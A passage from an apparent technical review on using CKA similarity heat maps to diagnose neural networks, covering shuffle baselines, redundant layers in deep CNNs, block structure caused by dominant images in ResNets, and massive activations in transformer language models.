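*Objectives Matter* (2023), a study of image Transformers, reports no noticeable differences in results between batches of 32 and 1,024 inputs, or between totals of 1,000 and a million examples. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) studied the same kind of network as Nguyen and colleagues had earlier, and kept the batches of 256 and the ten passes to let the estimate converge. Some researchers instead score a single random batch, a shortcut that *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) contrasts with the more principled approach of averaging over batches.

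Settings that worked for one family of networks may not be enough for another. Xiong and colleagues found that the variance of CKA estimates between two models does not always follow the rate theory predicts. A simple check is to compute the map separately on two halves of the inputs and see whether the pattern of interest appears in both.

### Baselines

Whether a CKA of 0.7 is high or low depends on the score that shuffled inputs, an untrained network or another seed would give.

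Shuffling the inputs shows what score to expect from unrelated representations. Gröger and colleagues keep one representation fixed, shuffle the rows of the other and recompute the score, at least 200 times. They take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ and rescale the observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), setting anything below the threshold to zero. If s is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. The calibrated scores closely match debiased CKA, and the method also works for similarity scores that have no debiased version. It adds little computation because shuffling only rearranges a Gram matrix that already exists. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took an extra 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

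When rows are not independent, as with tokens from the same sentence, the shuffle has to preserve their grouping, for example by moving whole blocks of rows.

Searching for the best match also inflates the score, because the maximum over many pairs of layers tends to rise with the number of pairs, even if none of the layers are related. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, take the maximum again, and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima.

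In the main application, these corrections weakened a trend reported in earlier work, that language models' representations become more like those of image models as the language models improve. Across 204 model pairs and 1,024 image-text pairs, the correlation between a language model's capability and its highest linear CKA with an image model was 0.86. Calibration reduced it to 0.45. With debiased CKA, the correlation was 0.65 before correcting for the search over layers and −0.01 after. Much of the apparent trend came from the larger models having more and wider layers.

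Within one network, almost any two layers will score above the shuffled baseline, because each layer computes its output from earlier ones. An untrained network of the same design is a stricter baseline. Patterns that already appear there come from the design and the inputs, not from training. Kornblith and colleagues found that the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, resembled each other far more than they resembled those of untrained networks, so training must account for much of that similarity.

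Training the same design from other seeds shows how much a map varies between ordinary runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained ten networks of each design for their CKA analysis. A pattern that appears for only one seed may be a fault of that run, while one that appears for every seed is more likely to come from the design or the training data. The comparison networks should have the same width, because Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks resemble each other more across seeds, especially in their early layers, so a low score between two narrow networks might be normal.

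### Reading a normal map

A heat map is symmetric about its diagonal, which is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself. In a typical healthy network, neighbouring layers are similar and the score falls as layers get further apart. Fixing the colour scale at 0 to 1 prevents small differences from looking large.

Residual networks, or ResNets, group their layers into blocks. Each block has a shortcut, called a residual connection, that adds the block's input x to f(x), the output of the layers inside. The block's output, x + f(x), therefore still contains x, while the activations inside the block need not resemble it.

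Suppose x varies along one direction with variance 4, and f(x) adds unrelated variation with variance 1 along a perpendicular direction. The CKA between x and x + f(x) is 4/√(4² + 1²), or 0.97. The CKA between x and f(x) alone is zero.

A map that includes activations from both after each shortcut and inside the blocks alternates between high and low scores, like a checkerboard. Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in a 62-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it came from the architecture and was not a pathology. When they plotted the two kinds of activations on separate maps, the alternation disappeared and a broader pattern became easier to see. The network processes images at three successively lower resolutions, and layers at the same resolution resembled each other more than layers at different ones.

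Nguyen and colleagues saw the same checkerboard in their smaller ResNets. In a 38-layer design, maps comparing networks trained from two different seeds looked much like the map of a single network, so the pattern was reproducible. They also trained a linear probe on each layer. In networks with an ordinary map, probe accuracy kept rising towards the output, which is evidence that the later layers were still useful.

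## Layers that add nothing: the original case of excess depth

The claim that CKA can reveal pathology goes back to an experiment in which Kornblith and colleagues deepened an image classifier by repeating its layers. The later layers of the deepest version were defective in the sense that they did not make the classes easier to tell apart, as each layer of a classifier should.

### Repeating the layers of a plain network

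The original network had ten layers: eight convolutional layers, a step that averages each filter's output over all positions, and an output layer. It was a plain network, with no residual connections. Kornblith and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, along with three deeper networks that had two, four and eight times as many convolutional layers.

| Convolutional layers | Total layers | Mean accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images |
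|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 93.9% | 61 |
| 16 | 18 | 94.8% | 52 |
| 32 | 34 | 93.7% | 63 |
| 64 | 66 | 91.3% | 87 |

On the CKA heat map of the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one.

To test whether these layers still improved the representation, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to recognise the ten classes. In the shallower networks, probe accuracy kept rising towards the output. In the 66-layer network, it levelled off less than halfway through, so most of the layers did not improve it.

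The 62-layer ResNet with the checkerboard map showed no such pattern, although it was almost as deep, so depth alone does not explain the defect. Residual connections do not always prevent it, however. Nguyen and colleagues later found blocks of very similar layers in larger ResNets and could delete some of those layers with little loss of accuracy.

### What accuracy missed

In this experiment, comparing the accuracy of all four networks would have shown that the deepest one had a problem. Accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points when the depth doubled, fell back to about its starting level at 34 layers and dropped to 91.3% at 66.

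Without the other networks for comparison, 91.3% would not have looked unusual for a simple CNN, since the narrower ten-layer networks that Kornblith and colleagues used to test layer matching averaged only 89.4%. A disappointing score also has many possible causes, such as overfitting or a poor learning rate. The heat map narrowed the possibilities by showing where in the network the representation had stopped changing much.

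The map did not show why accuracy fell. Layers that only pass along a good representation would leave accuracy unchanged. Probe accuracy stopped improving in the first half of the 66-layer network, so its early layers had probably already produced a worse representation than the 18-layer network's final one. Removing the later layers would therefore save computation but probably not bring accuracy back to 94.8%.

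### Why high similarity does not prove that a layer is useless

A layer can make an important change that barely affects CKA, because CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions. If a layer adds a low-variance direction that separates cats from dogs, its CKA with the previous layer can stay close to 1 while the accuracy of a cat-versus-dog probe rises from chance to perfect.

Rotating a representation leaves CKA at exactly 1, but it can change which activations are negative, and therefore what the next ReLU does.

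Small changes can also add up, so the first and last of 30 layers may be very different even if every layer has a CKA of 0.99 with its neighbour. Kornblith and colleagues' finding avoids this problem because it concerns similarity to the last layer. If many small changes had accumulated, the early layers would have low similarity to the last one.

The probes tested more directly whether the layers were useful. A probe on layer 30 amounts to a shorter network that keeps the first 30 layers and replaces the rest with a new output layer. If the probe is as accurate as the full network, the remaining layers are not needed to classify those images. They might still do something the probe does not test, such as making the answers more resistant to noise.

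CKA is a practical first step because it needs no labels and no separate classifier for every layer. In this case, CKA and the probes pointed to roughly the same part of the network, which makes the diagnosis much stronger than either result alone.

### Similar layers in large language models

Most large language models are Transformers with residual connections, in which each layer adds its update to a running total called the residual stream. Several recent studies have examined whether the later layers do enough to justify the computing resources they use, but most did not use CKA.

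*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) argues that nearly half of the layers in many large language models contribute less than expected. Its measure of similarity is angular distance, the angle between a token's activations at two layers divided by 180 degrees. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers were at a distance below 0.2, or 36 degrees, from the layer before.

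They also removed one layer at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a deep layer usually made little difference to the score, while removing an early one could lower it severely. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in 26 protein language models, using tests that included layer skipping and representation similarity.

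Sun and colleagues blame a common design called Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each layer's calculation but not the residual stream itself. The stream grows with depth, so the updates from late layers become small in comparison. To test this, they trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. In the Pre-LN model, the deep layers were similar and easy to remove. In the Post-LN model, which normalised the stream after each addition, this was true of the early layers instead.

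### What similarity to expect from residual connections

Residual connections make neighbouring layers similar even if every layer contributes something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, analysed an idealised network in which all the updates have the same covariance and none are correlated with each other. At layer l, the stream is the sum of l updates. A later layer m shares those l updates and has m − l more, so the covariance between the two layers is l times that of a single update. The layers' own covariances are l and m times that of a single update, which gives

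CKA = l² / (l × m) = l/m.

Layers 31 and 32 would have a CKA of 0.97, although layer 32 adds as much as layer 1 did. The average CKA over the heat map of a network with L layers is (L + 1)/(2L), or just over one half.

Small angles are also expected, because in this idealised network the angular distance between neighbouring layers is already below 0.2 for layers 2 and 3 and keeps shrinking with depth. The small distances that Sun and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of idle layers, and their removal tests are stronger evidence.

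Gahtan and colleagues computed linear CKA between the layers of 16 language models, using 10,000 passages of text. They summarised each model by its "effective depth", which is 1 divided by the average score in the heat map. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, but its effective depth was only about 1.5. The idealised network would score 1.94 at the same depth, so the result suggests much less waste than a comparison of 1.5 with 32 would imply.

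Fifteen of the 16 models scored below the idealised value for their depth, mostly because their updates were correlated. To see how much of this came from training, the researchers measured nine of the designs with random weights and found effective depths in the same low range. When effective depth is converted back to average CKA, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.68 after training and 0.89 with random weights. Qwen3.5-4B instead scored higher after training, at about 0.92 compared with 0.66.

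A high average CKA in a residual network is therefore not evidence that training left layers unused. This objection does not apply directly to the 2019 result, because the 66-layer network had no residual connections and the probes provided separate evidence.

### Whether late layers are useful

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream and the cosine similarity between the two. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size dropped sharply around the middle of the network, where the cosine similarity also changed from mostly negative to positive. This change in sign suggests that the later layers strengthen existing features instead of erasing them.

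They then skipped layers while the model processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on how the model processed later tokens. But it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers each seem to refine the next prediction without building much on each other's results.

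Whether a layer is necessary can depend on the criterion, which helps to reconcile the skipping results with those of Sun and colleagues. A multiple-choice score changes only if the model picks a different option, so it can miss a change in the probabilities. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger one on maths.

Deeper models may also spread similar work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Kornblith and colleagues had found something similar with CKA in image classifiers, where the extra layers of a deeper network fit between those of a shallower one.

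In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed roughly constant in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Neither harder problems nor training for long reasoning increased it. However, the share depends heavily on how it is defined. On the same school maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's shift from building features to refining its answer came at layer 46 of 64 when measured by cosine similarity, but at layers 57 and 59 by two criteria based on predictions read from intermediate layers.

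*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's use of depth can vary with task difficulty. On a relational reasoning task, models trained with fewer constraints used more layers overall to combine information, and reached plausible answers earlier when the task was easier.

Similar layers can also improve predictions by averaging out errors. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the angle between the activations of neighbouring layers in the Pythia family of language models. Each middle layer turned the activations by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth.

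They also fitted a formula relating loss, a measure of prediction error, to width, depth and the amount of training data, using about 200 results from another family of models. The part of the loss that depended on depth fell approximately as 1/depth, although the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, so other rates are possible. Liu and colleagues attribute this to many layers making nearly the same correction with different errors, which partly cancel. If so, doubling the depth would roughly halve this part of the loss. Such a model uses its layers inefficiently, but removing them would still make its predictions worse.

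### When extra depth does harm

Transformers can also get worse when they are too deep, as the plain CNNs did. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), a standard Pre-LN transformer stopped improving after 256 layers and had a higher loss at 512, although the 512-layer result in the main comparison comes from a single seed.

A different design can postpone the problem. Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth of the residual stream. This lowered the loss in their models, which had 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But *LayerRoPE* reports that the method got worse beyond 96 layers, and *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not make models use their later layers more. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their later layers more.

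Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, changed the residual connections of a Post-LN design and trained it with more than 1,000 layers. The modified design outperformed Pre-LN at every depth they tried, from 64 to 1,024 layers. The number of layers a network can use therefore depends partly on its architecture, so a fixed depth limit would be a poor way to identify pathology.

### Removing layers during training

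If the last layers of a network add nothing, removing them before training ends saves computation. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito tested this on image classifiers in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026), building on the "tunnel effect" that Masarczyk and colleagues described in 2023. In networks with this effect, the early layers make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers, called the tunnel, compress the representation with little effect on accuracy.

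Masarczyk and colleagues placed the start of the tunnel after the first layer whose linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. This is close to the probe test that Kornblith and colleagues used, but it requires a fully trained network. Sciandra and colleagues needed a signal that was available earlier, and their method works as follows:

1. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, calculate every layer's ratio of variance within classes to variance between classes. A fixed sample of 5% of the training images is enough.
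2. Compare each ratio with its value after the first epoch. If it has risen, treat the layer as one that extracts features. If it has fallen, treat the layer as part of the classifier, because the images of each class have moved closer together relative to the distance between classes.
3. Wait until these labels have stayed the same for 15 epochs.
4. Remove the layers after the split, add a new output layer and continue training.

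The method removed between 35.2% and 94.2% of the parameters, depending on the network and dataset. Across 21 combinations, the shortened networks had a better average accuracy rank than the full ones, 1.86 against 2.86, but the difference was not statistically significant. It made the cut after 7.9% to 52% of the planned epochs, so the reduction in training time varied widely.

These results support the idea that many trailing layers are unnecessary, but they do not show that CKA can find them. Sciandra and colleagues chose the cut using a ratio that measures how well one layer separates the classes and does not compare layers. They used CKA only in a supplementary analysis, to check whether the representations changed at the split.

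Other methods do use similarity between layers to choose which ones to remove. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) does this for models that control robots from images and instructions. Its method finds runs of layers with very similar representations, keeps the first layer of each run and removes the most redundant of the others.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) compresses language models by merging groups of similar layers, which need not be adjacent. It normally groups them by cosine similarity and switches to linear CKA when the cosine scores produce a degenerate grouping, but it treats CKA as the better measure for analysing a model's overall structure.

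A summary of the whole heat map is less useful for choosing which individual layers to remove. Gahtan and colleagues ranked layers by how much each one changed the CKA-based effective depth, but the ranking poorly predicted the effect of removing them. A simpler score, based on the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, worked better.

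## Blocks of near-identical layers and the few inputs that cause them

Nguyen and colleagues found redundant layers in ResNets whose accuracy did not indicate a problem. On the CKA heat maps of their larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers formed one bright square because the layers in the run were all very similar to one another. They called this pattern block structure. These blocks are distinct from the residual blocks that make up a ResNet, and one can span many residual blocks.

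### Where block structure appears

The networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. Some had the standard width and 32 to 164 layers, while others had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of filters. The similarity maps of the smallest networks showed only the usual checkerboard. As the networks became deeper or wider, block structure appeared, mostly in the last two of the three stages. Its size and position varied with the seed, but it appeared in every training run of the large designs that the researchers compared. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections, so those connections are not its only cause.

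Held-out accuracy did not fall when the block appeared:

| Network | Block structure | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, standard width | No | 94.0% |
| ResNet-110, standard width | Yes | 94.3% |
| ResNet-38, 2 times standard width | No | 95.1% |
| ResNet-38, 10 times standard width | Yes | 95.7% |

ResNet-110 has two and a half times as many layers as ResNet-44 and classifies three more images per 1,000 correctly. Anyone comparing the two on accuracy alone would choose ResNet-110, which has the block of near-identical layers. By contrast, the 66-layer plain network that Kornblith and colleagues studied was less accurate than shallower versions.

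The block is a sign that a network is large for its task. To test whether it depends on a network's absolute size or its size relative to the training data, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same designs on fewer images, keeping the classes balanced. Narrower and shallower networks that had no block after training on the full dataset developed one after training on a small part of it. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, deep networks needed more layers before a block appeared.

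### The dominant first component

The eigenvalue form of CKA shows that a single principal component can bring the score close to 1 if it carries most of the variance. Nguyen and colleagues found such a component in every layer of the block, and its pattern across the images stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When they removed it from each representation, the block almost disappeared from the heat map. In networks without a block, the first component carried only a small share of the variance, and removing it left the map mostly unchanged.

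The layers in the block still transformed their input non-linearly rather than simply copying it. They would have been linear if their ReLUs had never output zero, but the share of zeros was similar inside and outside the block.

This transformation did little to separate the classes. Linear probes hardly improved within the block, unlike in networks with an ordinary map. The researchers also compared probes on activations before and after each shortcut rejoined the main path, and concluded that the shortcuts are important for preserving the representation through the block.

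They then deleted residual blocks one at a time, starting from the end of each stage. They kept the shortcuts, which carried the representation past the deleted layers unchanged. In networks with block structure, deletions from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy, while networks without it were more sensitive. The accuracy loss also varied between seeds of the same design, and appeared to depend on how large and clear the block structure was. Depth alone cannot explain that variation, because the networks had the same number of layers.

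These layers are defective if a layer should improve accuracy enough to justify the computation it uses. High CKA can suggest such a defect, but a layer's place in the block does not prove that a network can do without it. Block structure often extended into the last stage, whereas the researchers reported small accuracy losses from removing layers in the middle stage.

### Tracing the component to particular images

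In a network with block structure, many layers shared the same dominant component. But between two networks trained from different seeds, the layers inside the blocks were very dissimilar, even though layers outside the blocks showed some resemblance. These findings seemed hard to reconcile, and they left open whether the component was noise from a particular training run or a real property of the images. The same three researchers investigated this in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

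The researchers began by projecting the test images onto the first component of a layer inside the block. In a 164-layer ResNet, most images had small projected values, but a separate group, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images were dominant in layers 250 and 500 of the heat map, which counts every intermediate step as a layer. Networks without block structure had no such group, and the images with the largest values differed between layers.

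In one network, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, in various shades. In a second network of the same design but with a different seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots.

The dominant images also had much larger activations than typical images, and these activations pointed in similar directions. A small invented example shows why a few such images are enough to control CKA. Suppose that ordinary activations have an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. In addition, 2% of the images have an activation of 30 along one further direction. The variance along that direction is

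0.02 × 0.98 × 30² ≈ 17.6,

compared with 1 for all the others together. So 2% of the images produce about 95% of the variance. Two layers that share only this component, and are otherwise unrelated, have a CKA above 0.999.

The same calculation explains the low scores between seeds. If 2% of the images are dominant in each of two networks, but none are dominant in both, the CKA between the networks is below 0.001. This can happen even if the networks classify the images equally well.

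Photographs with blue backgrounds may often show aeroplanes or ships, so shared backgrounds do not prove that colour causes the large activations. To separate colour from content, the researchers filled an entire image with the colour of its top-left pixel. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white images produced much smaller ones. The reverse happened in the network whose dominant images had white backgrounds. Green images did not produce large activations in either network. Colour alone was therefore enough to cause the large activations.

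Finally, they removed the images with the largest projections from the test set and recomputed the heat map. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three training runs of the 164-layer network they examined. In one run, removing the top 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 test images, was enough. The first component's share of the variance also fell sharply. Removing the same number of images at random would be a useful control, since it would leave most of the dominant ones in place.

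The number of dominant images differs between networks. In a batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant for a wide 38-layer network and 2 for a 164-layer network of standard width. Anyone repeating the diagnosis should therefore check the distribution of projections before deciding how many images to remove.

The maps also depend on the test images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still had a block when tested on distorted CIFAR-10 images or on CIFAR-100, but their maps were very different on the tissue images, which look nothing like the training photographs.

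### How the block develops during training

The block forms early. In a 110-layer network, the first component began to carry most of the variance after about 30 training steps. The heat map changed little after epoch 20 of 300.

But the dominant images continued to change long after that. The researchers compared each saved version of the network with the final one and found that the representations inside the block were very different from their final form during the first half of training. In a 164-layer network, they followed one image that was dominant at the end. Its projection collapsed at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations also differed most from the final ones.

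Two similar-looking heat maps can therefore come from very different representations. Each map compares the layers of one network at one moment, so it shows that the layers are similar but not what makes them similar. Checking whether a block has stayed the same requires comparing the two versions of the network directly or looking at their dominant images.

### Remedies and their effect on accuracy

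If background colour causes the block, making colour less reliable during training should weaken the block. The researchers tested this by randomly dropping colour channels and varying the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images. The block became much less visible in large networks, which supports this explanation.

They also designed a remedy that does not require knowing which feature is responsible. It adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the first component of a layer carries more than 20% of the variance:

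penalty = α × max(λ₁/Σλᵢ − 0.2, 0).

Here λ₁/Σλᵢ is the first component's share of the variance, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose the 20% threshold after examining networks without a block. Calculating all the components at every training step would be slow, so they estimated only the first, using power iteration. This method keeps a running guess at the component's direction and improves it at each step by multiplying it by XᵀX, where X is the centred representation of the current batch. The length of the result estimates λ₁.

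The penalty eliminated the block without lowering accuracy:

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10 times width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-218 | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, 10 times width | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10 times width | 80.3% | 81.4% |

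Across all the networks tested, the gains were 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 to 1.4 on the reduced version of CIFAR-10. The gains were therefore largest when the network was big for the amount of data or the task was harder.

Some existing training methods had a similar effect on the heat map. Shake-Shake regularisation, which mixes the outputs of parallel branches in random proportions during training, removed the block at every network size the researchers tried. Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, weakened the block but left it visible in the largest networks. Training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 also weakened it, especially in deep networks.

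*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* gives a detailed accuracy comparison only for the penalty. For the other methods, it states only in general terms that training that reduces the first component's dominance gave slightly higher accuracy than standard training. The penalty, Shake-Shake and transfer learning also made networks from different seeds more similar.

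The researchers caution against concluding that the block had lowered accuracy. Any change to training that removes the block may also affect accuracy in other ways. Shake-Shake, for example, adds randomness that can reduce overfitting whether or not a network has a block. The penalty is more specific, but it still changes how the network spreads variance in many layers at once. The results show, however, that these networks can reach the same accuracy without block structure.

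### Defect or harmless trait

There is a good case that block structure is harmless and that linear CKA exaggerates it. The block disappears when a small share of the images, the dominant ones, is removed, so the layers do not arrange most of the test set in nearly the same way. Linear CKA magnifies the effect because the dot product grows with the size of the activations. A cosine kernel, which ignores that size, and RBF kernels of several widths were also sensitive to the dominant images, but linear CKA produced particularly strong blocks. Without those images, no kernel produced a large block.

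A network can have large activations for blue backgrounds without using blue to choose its answer, because its later layers might ignore the direction of those activations. One way to find out would be to change the backgrounds of the test images and count how many predicted classes change.

The few images that dominate CKA cannot explain the probe and deletion results, because those results depend on accuracy, which counts every image equally. If the layers in the middle stage contributed much to classifying the other images, deleting them would lower accuracy noticeably. These layers are therefore redundant, even though linear CKA exaggerates their similarity.

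Whether the dominance of background colour is a defect depends on what the network is for. If someone used a layer in the block to search for similar pictures, ranking them by the dot product of their activations, a search with a blue-background picture could return other blue pictures whatever they contain, and retraining from another seed could replace blue with white. That would be a defect in a search tool even if the classifier's answers were unaffected. For classification alone, the evidence supports calling some middle-stage layers wasteful but does not show that the colour component causes mistakes.

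Neither problem was apparent from the accuracy of 94.3%. CKA showed which layers to examine, and the first component then showed which images were responsible.

### Very large activations in transformers

The researchers studied dominant images in large networks trained on fairly small datasets and left open whether language models behave the same way. Transformers do have very large activations, usually called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as extreme outliers in the residual stream, often several orders of magnitude above typical values, that appear only in intermediate layers. They tend to occur on tokens that carry little meaning, particularly a special marker at the beginning of the text.

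Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single token of this kind can create a dominant direction. Take the activations for one text at one layer, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activations and R the total squared length of all the others. The first token contributes M along its own direction. The other tokens contribute αR along the same direction, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely they line up with it. The strongest direction must carry at least as much as this one, so its share of the total is at least

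(M + αR) / (M + R).

If a text has 500 tokens and the first token's activation vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is above 99.9% even when α is zero. Centring does not solve the problem, because subtracting the average over 500 tokens removes only about 1/500 of the first token's activation vector.

The researchers then tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B, a language model. They removed the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token, which kept that token's vector no more than twice as long as the others. They used entropy to measure how widely the activations were spread, with values near zero when one direction dominates. Entropy normally dropped to 0.02 bits, but after the change it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits.

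They did not compute CKA. But if CKA is computed with individual tokens as rows, including the first token of each text, those first tokens can dominate the score as the blue images did. This should produce a block of near-identical layers where the massive activations persist.

A comparison of two Pythia language models fits this prediction. *Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) computed linear CKA between the 1.4-billion and 410-million-parameter versions, which both have 24 layers. Roughly layers 4 to 22 formed one large block with scores close to 1. Only 3 of the larger model's 24 layers were most similar to the layer at the same position in the smaller model.

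Debiased CKA and the standard estimate both gave an average score of 0.898 for corresponding layers, so the block was not caused by having too few inputs. It also depended on training, since the average was about 0.06 when Yenugula replaced the smaller model with an untrained copy. Massive activations could still be the cause, because debiasing does not reduce the weight of a dominant component. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that these activations begin at layer 5 in the smaller Pythia model, close to where the block starts. Recomputing the map without the first token of each text would test the connection.

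Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LastOPD*. They were training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the activations of the larger Qwen3-4B, and wanted to know which layers to pair. Before training, the CKA between the models' middle layers was as high as 0.99, although the smaller model scored 24.5% on a set of maths problems and the larger one 82.9%. The CKA map was also of little help in pairing the layers, because the best match for each of the smaller model's layers 1 to 15 was the larger model's layer 6.

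The researchers traced the high scores to a few channels (positions in the residual stream). The largest channel's average activation was 47 times that of the median channel in the smaller model and 57 times in the larger one. When the researchers removed the top 1% of channels (20 of 2,048 in one model and 25 of 2,560 in the other) and recomputed the map, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth. The correspondence was still incomplete, since layers 16 to 26 of the larger model were not the best match for any layer of the smaller one.

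### When massive activations affect CKA

The effect of massive activations depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them needed hundreds of components.

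The results also depend on which tokens are measured. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's activation vector in LLaMA3 8B is far longer than the others, so the smaller values in *Model Internal Sleuthing* may come from measuring different tokens.

If each row is an average over a text's tokens, the first token can affect every row. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such averages gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. The study therefore left out the first token. CKA would be less affected, because centring removes anything that is the same in every row. But if the texts differ in length, the first token makes up a larger part of the average in short texts than in long ones, so a component that mostly tracks text length would remain after centring.

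*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) examines several chat models using only the last token of each text, which avoids the first token's direct effect. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, CKA fell at certain layers even though the first component barely changed from one layer to the next. The drops followed changes in the top three components together. The largest eigenvalues were nearly equal, so no single component could mask changes in the others.

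### What a block means in a transformer

Some researchers treat blocks in language models as redundancy. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* found a large middle block in representative CKA maps from its study of 13 models, though the extent of the similarity varied greatly. SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, or 630 pairs of layers. In SmolLM3-3B, 590 of these pairs had a CKA of at least 0.8, compared with 146 in Qwen3-4B.

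The study emphasises that similar pairs of non-adjacent layers outnumber similar adjacent pairs by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. Much of this difference arises because a 36-layer model has 17 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. In Qwen3-4B, 91% of adjacent pairs reached the similarity threshold, compared with 19% of non-adjacent pairs.

The researchers used similarity between layers to halve the models' depth, then retrained them for 500 steps. This is a weaker test of redundancy than the ResNet deletions, because retraining can repair the damage from removing useful layers. Determining whether a layer was idle in the original model requires measuring performance after removing it but before any retraining.

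Massive activations themselves may be useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes them as acting like a constant regardless of the input, and notes that setting even the largest few to zero makes a model collapse. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect them to attention sinks, where many attention operations concentrate on the first token, and suggest that these sinks let a layer skip mixing information between tokens when mixing would not help.

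*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, after which the first token's representation points in almost the same direction for every input. It describes this as a collapse into a few dimensions and argues that the collapse causes attention sinks.

Zeroing a transformer's massive activations may make its performance collapse only because its later layers learned to work with them. A model trained without them might perform equally well. The ResNet penalty acted throughout training, so the networks had a chance to adapt. Yang and colleagues tried something closer to this by leaving the largest channels out of the training signal that made the small model imitate the larger one. The small model's final maths score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. But this changed what the small model had to copy, without removing the channels from the model itself.

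Large activations can be useful, so researchers may want to reduce their influence on CKA without treating them as a fault. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA between a language model's activations for clean and altered text. Comparing maps with and without such dimensions is more informative than using either alone, because the removed dimensions are still part of what the model computes.

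Some blocks also appear under measures that are less sensitive to outliers. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (2024) found two blocks in each of the speech models it examined. One covered about two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers, and the other usually covered the last four or five. The same blocks appeared under a measure based on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in two layers. That measure counts every input equally, so a few unusual inputs could not have produced the blocks.

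## Models with equal accuracy and different weaknesses

In Kornblith and colleagues' experiment with excess depth, the deepest network's lower accuracy gave some warning of a problem. A serious weakness is harder to detect when a network has it but is as accurate as one that doesn't. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs in *No Free Efficiency*, attacked them in several ways and used CKA to look for an internal explanation.

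### Pairs matched on accuracy

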